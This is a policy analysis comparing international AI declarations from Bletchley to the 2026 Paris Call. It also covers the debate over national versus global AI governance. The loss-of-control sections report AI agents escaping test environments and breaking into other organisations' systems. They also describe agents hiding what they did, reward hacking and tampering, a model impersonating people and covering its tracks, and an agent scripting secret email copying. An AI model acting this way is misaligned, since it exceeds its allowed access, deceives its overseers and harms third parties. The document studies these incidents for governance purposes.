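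This section of the statement does not specify a harm or what would cause it. It uses the verbs "note" and "recognise", which are among the weakest in diplomatic language. The signers expect companies to take the lead. Even so, some of the wording comes from the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments found it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of frontier risks.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
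|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest danger named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Frontier AI | Defined, with its own paragraphs | Only praise for the earlier summits | Not mentioned |
| Need for better understanding | "Especially urgent" for frontier risks | Effects on jobs | "Important" for "potential security aspects" |
| Next step on safety | International research network | More work on information integrity and transparency | Voluntary Trusted AI Commons |

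Some accounts make the declaration sound more concerned with danger than it is. Free Malaysia Today wrote that the declaration "struck a cautious tone" on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these. According to the Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that safety and trust were "at the centre", but only one of the declaration's seven sections is about trust.

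### The draft of 10 February

A draft from nine days before the summit's main session shows that negotiators had already settled this wording. The draft is in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), which officials sent to the member states' representatives.

Compared line by line, the passages on safety and security are identical:

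- The first sentence already describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as foundational.
- The clause on "potential security aspects" already calls better understanding "important", and names no danger.
- The measures are already "industry-led" and "voluntary", and policy frameworks already have to "enable innovation".
- The Trusted AI Commons is already "voluntary and non-binding".

Elsewhere, officials filled in blanks and corrected the English. For example, they replaced the placeholder signers A, B and C with real countries and changed "complimentarily" to "complementarity".

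The safety wording did not change after 10 February, so a late dispute over that wording can't have caused the one-day delay in publishing the declaration. This supports the Indian government's explanation that it was waiting for more signatures. But the Council's paper calls the attached text "revised", so an earlier version existed, and governments may have removed stronger language from it. The revised draft does not show whether they did, or who asked them to.

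### From 86 countries to 91 endorsers

The published totals of endorsers for the New Delhi declaration combine countries with organisations and come from different dates. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration when it came out on 21 February. Business Standard (2026) gives the combined figure of 88. A later list from the AI Impact Summit has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

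CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists a total of 91 signatories, including countries and organisations. A Chinese commentary by 天天值得买 (2026), *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署*, also gives 91 and explains that others joined after more than 80 countries had signed. The total includes at least two organisations, so at most 89 of the signatories are countries.

The list of 89 includes China and Britain, as well as Russia and Iran, which did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. It also includes several pairs of adversaries, such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

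### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, did not explain the decision in his speech to the summit, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He welcomed the move from talking about safety to talking about impact, but suspected the change was mostly "cosmetic". He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

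Brookings infers from the signature that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new global bodies. The text supports this inference. The signers promise to respect national sovereignty and commit to hardly anything. They also do not mention the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signers had promised to start and which Kratsios accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

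The New Delhi Declaration omits three of the four words that reportedly troubled American officials in Paris: "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". The fourth, "open", appears only in "open-source", a cause the Trump administration supports.

This explains why signing required little of the United States, but not what it stood to gain. One likely gain was trade. In his speech, Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck" for AI and promoted American chips and models, along with new finance to help developing countries buy them. The declaration is largely about spreading AI to those countries. On the same day, the United States and India also signed a bilateral declaration on AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reported. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India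 joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during the same week. Refusing to sign the host's main text that week would have been awkward.

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Kananaskis

G7 leaders also changed their vocabulary, although the group's membership stayed the same. In Hiroshima in May 2023, they set "trustworthy AI" as their common goal and began talks on generative AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

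The code aims at "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI but also lists dangers that companies should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, and it covers nuclear weapons and hacking, which the Seoul ministers later left out of their criteria for severe risk. Governments used reassuring adjectives and named the dangers in the same document, which departs from the pattern of Paris and New Delhi.

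By the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, Donald Trump had returned to office. The leaders titled their statement "AI for Prosperity" and wrote mainly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI and about AI's energy demand. They now used the adjectives "secure, responsible and trustworthy" for AI, and no longer included "safe".

The earlier work continues through an OECD scheme in which companies publish reports on how they follow the Hiroshima code. Brookings reports that a second version of the scheme is in preparation. But what the leaders signed in 2025 does not mention that they had once asked developers to check whether their models could copy themselves.

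### Lost interest or a wider agenda

Some observers conclude from these texts that governments stopped taking extreme risks seriously. Others think the hosts widened the agenda so that more governments would sign.

The first explanation fits the United States best. In Paris and New Delhi, its representatives openly attacked the attention that earlier summits had paid to safety. The explanation fits Finland and Norway badly, because both signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 and then launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models seven months later. They may have changed their minds because of the break-ins by AI agents that summer, but their February signatures are poor evidence that they had dismissed the danger before. The explanation also fits Britain badly, since it said it refused to sign in Paris because the text was too weak on security.

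Discussion of the danger also continued outside the declarations. In New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented a new International AI Safety Report, which covers dangerous capabilities and ways to test for them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Nolan that loss of control and other risks came up "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but did not appear in the official outcome. People who share his concerns were the most likely to seek him out, so his impression may not hold for the delegations as a whole.

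The rising number of signatures and India's decision to wait a day for more both support the second explanation. Developing countries also had good reasons to want a wider agenda. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread desire to share in AI and a fear of being excluded from it. Some people thought the wider agenda was better in itself. In the University of Oxford's comment, Tasioulas welcomed the move in Paris away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

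The Paris and New Delhi statements widened the agenda, but they also dropped topics, which widening it did not require. India could have added a chapter on skills and still kept the Bletchley sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-six of the countries that signed in New Delhi had already accepted that phrase in 2023. They included India, China, Brazil and Kenya, so developing countries as well as Western ones had been willing to accept it.

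The New Delhi text most likely left out such a sentence to secure the American signature, given Kratsios's view of "speculative risks". That cannot fully explain the omission in Paris, because the United States refused to sign anyway. The French and Indian hosts seem to have preferred other subjects there. The G7 texts also suggest American influence, since Canada had no new members to win over at Kananaskis but did need the consent of a new American government. In each case the other signers were willing to accept a text that did not mention extreme risks, but this does not show what they believed about those risks.

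### What critics made of New Delhi

In an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" is good evidence for her view that the text suited the industry. That view explains less well why countries such as Cuba and Bhutan signed, since they have no large AI companies to please and may have wanted cheaper access to the technology.

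Stuart Russell, who hoped that binding laws would follow, thought the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". But the governments made very few. They use the word "committed" only once, about "advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". The Seoul Ministerial Statement would be a better starting point for a law against unacceptable risks, because in it governments at least described which AI abilities worried them.

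## Loss of human control: the joint calls of autumn 2026

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 did not name any dangers. In September and November that year, governments signed two texts about keeping advanced AI under human control. Over the summer, AI agents from several American companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. People call such events "loss of control", but they use the phrase for at least three different situations.

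### Three situations called loss of control

An operator may be unable to stop a particular system. If an agent copied itself to servers its owner couldn't reach, it could keep running after the owner shut down the original. The owner would have lost control of it even if it did nothing harmful. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class, only for the agent to hack the gym's booking system and cancel another customer's reservation. He didn't intend this, but he could presumably have switched the agent off at any time.

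In most of the summer's incidents, an agent got past its developer's safeguards, but the developer could still shut it down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A developer has to notice a problem before it can respond by shutting a system down, and the same article dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's first detection of suspicious activity to 19 July.

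Humanity as a whole may lose the ability to direct events. Russell raised this possibility in the same talk when he asked how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". The Bletchley wording barely covers the slow transfer of decisions to machines. The NDTV Profit opinion column *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* explains how competition could drive that transfer. Firms that delegate work to agents gain an advantage over firms that don't, so more and more firms delegate.

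Safeguard failures do not yet show that humanity will lose control. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the technology was far from the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes so capable that people can't control it. Bruce Schneier, a cybersecurity expert at Harvard, took a different view and pointed to the growing number of incidents. That number matters more if the incidents share a cause, such as a tendency of agents to hide what they do, than if each one came from a badly built test environment that engineers can repair.

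The remedies differ as well. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two approaches in AI safety research: alignment, which is meant to make agents reliably pursue what their developers intend, and external control, which is meant to contain agents from outside. Neither approach would do much to help a society that had handed its decisions to obedient agents.

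### The UN panel's brief on the July break-in

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September 2026, the day Finland and Norway launched their call. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Because the definition requires reliability, an operator who manages to stop an agent nine times out of ten may already have lost control of it. "Constrain" extends the definition to cases where developers' safeguards fail. The definition covers one system at a time, and the panel uses a separate term, "severe loss of control", for graver outcomes.

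Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control under three conditions: an agent has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it stops it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, he said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were taking part in a company's tests, so he presumably meant that they had reached working systems outside those tests.

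The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Its graver concern is that today's training methods may lead agents to acquire goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand, and hide what they have done. Developers often train agents by rewarding high scores. An agent may learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or to interfere with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering.

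Companies could solve the problem with better security if poor security were its only cause. But if training produces agents that look for ways around security, each improvement may last only until a more capable agent finds another loophole. The agents tried to hide their cheating, which supports the second, more serious explanation, though one summer's incidents can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it will spread.

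The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This position is sound, since not knowing a probability doesn't make it low, but it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. The panel reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but makes no recommendations.

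The brief relies on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. OpenAI limited what METR could see, so the panel's account of the agents' behaviour depends partly on what the company chose to show.

Some panel members were calmer in public than the UN's leadership. On 16 September, Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days later, panel members at an event in New York warned against apocalyptic language, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported. A journalist had asked them about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers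 believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation. Barral's employer has an interest in keeping people calm about AI, but Bengio, who has warned about AI for years, took much the same position.

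The brief does not represent any government's position. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. A government that supported the panel's creation does not thereby accept that training methods make agents deceptive. Guterres welcomed the brief and the call on the same day, and asked outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with the panel.

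### The Call for Control of 21 September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had acted because representatives of AI companies had expressed concerns, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The two leaders' text is about 240 words long, not counting the names.

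The signers begin with AI's benefits, then refer to "serious risks to safety and security". As evidence, they say they have recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name a company, a model or a date. The description fits the Hugging Face incident and others from the same summer. Anadolu reports that Anthropic disclosed three escapes from test environments by its Claude models and that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had posed as real people through fake accounts to get into a service for use in attempted cyberattacks, then tried to cover up what it had done.

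The signers state as fact, in their own name, that safeguards failed in these incidents. But they attribute to "leading scientists and executives" the warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

Their central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They do not define these three terms. On an ordinary reading, people direct a system when they set its goals, oversee it when they can see what it is doing, and control it when they can correct or stop it. An agent that hides its work escapes oversight even if its owner could still switch it off. The word "remain" implies that people are in control now, but the incidents in the same text cast some doubt on that.

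The sentence is about AI in general, not a particular system, so it can cover humanity's ability to direct events as well as a developer's ability to contain an agent. The call gives evidence only of failed safeguards. The signers also do not specify which humans should be in control, so a company that kept perfect control of its models and was accountable to nobody would satisfy the sentence.

Each of the three requests in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published has a different addressee.

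The signers ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. It is odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, because only a government can require every company to do it, and the signers do not promise to pass such a law. Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during tests. It could even have created an opportunity for a break-in if the developer had not secured the test environment first.

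The signers ask governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They address this request to themselves more clearly than any other. The passage on access continues a theme from New Delhi and may have made the call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

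The signers called on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states. Some reports made this sound firmer than it is. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a German-language report from cash.ch, describes a body that would set binding standards, but the signers did not call the standards binding. Hindustan Times pointed out that the call does not create a UN agency or a mandatory global testing regime.

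### Who signed the call, and when

On 21 September the call had 22 signatories, from 20 states and the European Commission. Most were presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ten of the 20 states, including Australia, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names. Both of the call's sponsors were among the ten that had not.

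A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Subtracting the Commission from 22 names leaves 21, so either another country had joined overnight or she counted Finland twice. Gill, the UN technology envoy, put the total at 32 states and the Commission by about 21 November.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined by 22 September. If France is one of the 32, it joined after that date. By then the French government was also preparing its own text. Britain had a rival plan too. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

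OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose agents had caused the trouble, are all American companies. None of the launch signers could regulate them in the United States, though the EU and other large markets can set conditions for sales within their borders.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and online. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it with a list of signatories as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

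The signers want to reduce both "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". None of the joint statements from Bletchley to New Delhi contains the phrase "loss of control". The Bletchley statement came closest, with "unintended issues of control".

The Paris signers do not define the term either, but they later mention "AI control incidents" that companies and governments could report to each other. An incident involves a particular system at a particular time, so they seem mainly to mean cases where an operator can't stop a system or a developer's safeguards fail. A gradual handover of decisions to machines would fit only if "growing autonomy" is read broadly.

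The table lists the main duties and the verbs that go with them.

| Duty | Who accepts it | Verb | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "Are committed" | No deadline |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | All signers | "Agree" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "Recognize the need" | No promise to change the law |
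| Offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Policy makers | "Commit" | Concerns about "systemic risks", on reasonable grounds |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit" | No set format or timing |
| Support evaluation by independent experts | Developers | "Commit" | Where "appropriate and proportionate", in line with existing practices |
| Build mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "Commit" | Operations "within their control" |
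| Share information on serious incidents | All signers | "Recognize the value" | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The shutdown duty applies "during training and internal use", which fills the gap left by the Call for Control. A developer must be able to stop an agent in the laboratory as well as after release. But the duty covers only operations within the developer's control. The developer could not shut down an agent that had copied itself to a stranger's servers, or a copy of the model that someone had downloaded, although people would most need a way to stop it in those cases.

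Developers address part of this problem by acknowledging the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a downloaded model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They do not promise to prevent it, and they want to preserve the benefits of publishing models openly. Several companies that signed, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release models this way.

The signers say they are "committed" to incident reporting and early warning, but in the details they only recognise the value of stronger arrangements. They want to share news of serious cyber and control incidents and of "precursor signals of serious harm". OpenAI disclosed a possible example of such a precursor on 18 November, nine days after it signed. According to Hindustan Times, an agent had written scripts after a reset to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected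 that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't certain. Nobody was harmed and no safeguard is known to have failed, so a reporting rule limited to actual damage would not have covered the case.

The firmest promise that governments make on their own is to give whistleblowers channels for raising concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". An employee who shared Coxon's fears could then take them to an official without resigning or going to the press. But a channel does not stop an employer from dismissing someone for using it, so governments whose employment law allows such dismissals would have to change it to keep the promise.

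Early accounts overstated the commitments in the text. ABC Color reported that policy makers had committed themselves to clarifying responsibility for large-scale harm, but they had only recognised the need to do so. Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary took part, but the United States did not sign.

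Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her remark suggests that Japan does not think the "common framework" commits states to identical rules. Libnanews also noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

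### From nine states and nine companies

The Dutch list names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

An early press count of six countries and ten companies left out Britain and Sierra Leone, which both appear on the Dutch government's list. The Dutch list is better evidence because the Netherlands is a signatory and published it the day after the meeting. Britain and the United States had made the same choice on every earlier text, from Bletchley to the first day of the Call for Control, but this list shows Britain signing without the United States. That exception counts against the view that Britain simply follows American policy on these statements.

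Around 21 November, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers. Two days later, Macron reported 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The number of states had doubled in two weeks, while only one or two more companies had joined.

The first list did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Five of the nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had been among the first to sign the Call for Control. The Paris Call mentions that earlier text as part of its groundwork.

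### What it means for governments and companies to sign one text

The November 2026 declaration was new in that companies and governments each accepted duties of their own in a single document. According to ABC Color, the French presidency said that it brought together commitments from AI companies for the first time, but sixteen companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, in a text separate from those of the governments. Hugging Face was also on an early list of supporters of the 2025 Paris Statement, though that statement gave it no specific duties.

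The format rules out a treaty in the usual sense, because a company can't be a party to one. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil agreement between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty. The Paris Call isn't that kind of contract either, because it contains no agreed exchange and no way to settle disputes.

A company's signature can still have consequences. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers had a strong responsibility for safety, but developers could say they had never agreed to the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic did agree to the wording on shutdown mechanisms, so employees, investors and journalists can quote it to them, and in some countries a regulator may treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

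Companies also know things that governments don't, such as whether a training run can technically be halted within minutes, so a duty they agree to is more likely to be workable. But companies may agree only to what they already do. The clause on independent evaluation uses "appropriate" twice and includes the condition "consistent with existing practices", which protects a company from having to change much. Policy makers even describe clearer liability as a way to give AI companies "legal certainty", although they mention the people harmed first.

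A shared text can also blur who has to act, so if nothing happens, companies and governments can each say they were waiting for the other. The signers write, "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. A company that signs this is promising to obey the standards, while a government could be promising to enforce them, or to write them if they don't exist.

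The sentence also depends on which national authorities exist and what they want. Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) are based in the United States, which did not sign. Only Cohere, Mistral AI and Synthesia have their headquarters in countries on the first list. The American companies must follow local rules where they sell their models, but the US government, which has the most power over their laboratories, has not accepted any duty under the text.

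### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Call for Control when it appeared. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to protect society but said that people are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself, and that politicians had overlooked this. He argued that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch, he wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing European legislation and anti-hacking laws and to hold developers liable. He thought that prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

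The call's wording partly supports him. Its account of the summer describes AI systems getting around safeguards and gaining access to computers, but mentions no company. Yet people had decided to build those systems, give them hacking exercises and connect them to networks with inadequate barriers. The UN panel's immediate lesson was also about human negligence, since it was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

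Thickstun's suspicion of the companies supports the same view. He told Anadolu that stories of powerful, unruly systems are a "sales pitch", and that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that put large companies at the centre of oversight. Losing control of a very capable system may reflect better on a company than failing to secure a test properly.

Both kinds of control can fail at once. Even if governments regulated OpenAI perfectly and it obeyed every rule, its engineers could still miss an agent that hid its activity, as they missed the July attack for days. Spielkamp could answer, probably rightly, that a company facing a huge fine would have watched its agents more closely. Closer monitoring would reduce the danger, but it would not help against behaviour that nobody yet knows how to detect, which is the panel's graver concern.

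Existing law may also fit these cases less well than he suggests. American anti-hacking law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI described its models' actions as unintended. A prosecutor would have to show that a person at the company meant the break-in to happen. Victims could sue for negligence without proving intent, so a lawsuit looks more promising than a prosecution. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in turnover. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could dispute whether it covers a break-in during internal tests.

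Heavy punishment could also discourage openness. The public learned of many of the incidents because companies disclosed them. Aviation authorities often protect pilots who report their own mistakes, on the theory that more reports prevent more crashes. An executive who risked prison might tell the lawyers before the regulator, or might not look for incidents at all. Governments could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident.

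Spielkamp's point about speed is harder to answer. An international institution would take years to set up, and the signers ask states only to explore one. But the signers don't have to choose between the two approaches. The European Commission signed the call and can still enforce the AI Act. Enforcement in the United States depends on a government that had joined neither text when the texts opened and that does not want to slow the industry.

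Punishing companies would do least about the slow loss of control that the NDTV Profit column describes. If firms and ministries handed their decisions to AI agents that worked as designed, prosecutors might find that nobody had broken a law.

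## Who should have authority: national governments or global bodies

In the autumn of 2026, officials from the United States, China and Barbados all spoke about the danger of AI that people can't control, but they disagreed about who should have the power to prevent it. The governments at Bletchley had wanted their joint work "to inform action at the national and international levels", according to the text that the UK government published, but they had not said who should decide if a national government and an international body disagreed.

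### Writing, checking and enforcing rules

An institution with authority over AI might write rules, check whether anyone breaks them, or punish those who do. Few international bodies can do all three. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for air travel, but a government that can't follow one may report how its practice differs. National authorities license the pilots and airlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't fine or arrest anyone.

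"Global governance of AI" could mean anything from a shared vocabulary for test results to a world regulator that can halt a training run. None of the summit statements proposes such a regulator. Speakers seldom specify which they mean, so their proposals can sound more different than they are.

### The American position

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, arguing that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He still supported some regulation, calling policies that protect the public "necessary to earn the public's trust" and preferring rules for particular uses and sectors to a general law on AI. He advised other governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". These two categories leave out bodies like the aviation organisation,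 which has real influence although its members keep the power to enforce.

According to The Indian Express, he said at the Security Council that September, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own capacity. The day before, President Trump had also rejected global control of AI, though he added that the United States would be careful. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the Trump administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations.

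Other American officials have left more room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and said that conversations with allies about certain national security threats were continuing. MeriTalk's *Klein* reports that Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, has encouraged other countries to adopt "performance-based" rules. Such rules generally set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. For example, a law might require a car to stop within a certain distance without prescribing the brakes. Although the administration refuses international rules for itself, it is trying to shape other countries' rules, and it wants to export American standards along with American chips and models.

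### The argument for national control

Kratsios did not set out his case as a formal argument, but his two speeches of 2026 state or imply these steps:

1. Nobody should govern a technology they do not understand.
2. International bodies do not yet understand AI well enough to govern it.
3. Global rules would slow AI down, and people would lose more than they gained.
4. National governments can manage the dangers if they build expertise and share what they learn.
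5. Authority over AI should therefore stay with national governments.

A strict requirement that regulators understand the technology they govern would rule out national governments too. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the United States accepted at Bletchley that nobody fully understands what such models can do. Regulators have had to govern other technologies before they understood them. Aviation authorities certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, before engineers knew how quickly repeated pressurisation would crack its cabin. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, and manufacturers in other countries learned from the investigation.

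A defender of Kratsios could reply that the Comet supports his point, because the certificate gave passengers false confidence. Also, if countries use different tests, one country's test may catch a danger that another's misses, whereas a flawed global test would fail everywhere. This is a good reason to let governments experiment with rules, but it doesn't justify having each of them build the same expertise from scratch. Kratsios partly concedes this by asking them to share best practices.

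Whether global rules would slow AI depends on the rule. Reporting serious incidents would take some staff time, while requiring a licence for every large training run could delay a model by months. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said had been "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. But national governments, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, have licensed reactors and cancelled or closed many of them. If excessive caution held nuclear power back, most of that caution came from national governments.

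A common rule can also save time, because a company that wants to sell a model in fifty countries could pass one test that all of them accept instead of fifty. Kratsios himself said the two main limits on AI adoption in America were a lack of public trust and regulatory certainty, and shared standards could help with both. The more serious worry is that international agreements change slowly, because many governments have to consent, while AI models improve within months. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on general duties and leaving the technical limits to experts who can revise them.

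The weakest step in the argument is the claim that national action is enough. On the day Kratsios spoke to the Council, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. Australian officials could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, however good their country's AI laws were. By Kratsios's count, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, and they have no vote on how Washington regulates those platforms.

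The best defence of national authority is that the government where a laboratory is based can control it most directly. The news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the attack on Hugging Face was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". If American law made companies pay for such damage wherever it happened, it would protect Australians as well. But this works only if the national government is willing to use its powers. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, and the code that technology companies accepted at his meeting in September is voluntary, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

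Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would count only against a global body with authority over states. It would not rule out an agreement between governments, and the United States had already begun to negotiate one with China.

### China's case for sovereignty and the United Nations

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 addresses human control of AI and its misuse by terrorists. It also asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products abroad, supports an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposes technological barriers. It favours discussions within the UN about creating a new international institution. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, keeps these themes and adds more on computing infrastructure and help for developing countries.

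Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization when China released the plan. President Xi Jinping put the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, according to Business Recorder (2025). At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke right after Kratsios and said, "We support the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance", as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. He also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", probably referring in part to American limits on chip exports.

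Support for the UN is compatible with an insistence on sovereignty if the UN's role is to host negotiations, agree on principles and organise aid, while each government regulates its own companies. China already regulates its companies, with rules on algorithms and training data and a requirement to label AI-generated content. Nothing in its public statements suggests that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. It had not signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call when the signatories of each were first counted, although both texts are about human control, which Beijing says it wants.

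China and the United States are closer on enforcement than their speeches suggest, since each wants to regulate its own developers. They differ over whether a UN body should set common principles. China could gain from such a body because developing countries would have most of the votes, and many of them share its dislike of export controls. The United States has less reason to share decisions about AI companies because the leading ones are American.

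Trump wrote on the morning of his September summit with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), however, describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. Trump may have been right that China was not asking for binding limits that week, but Xi was asking for more than the status quo.

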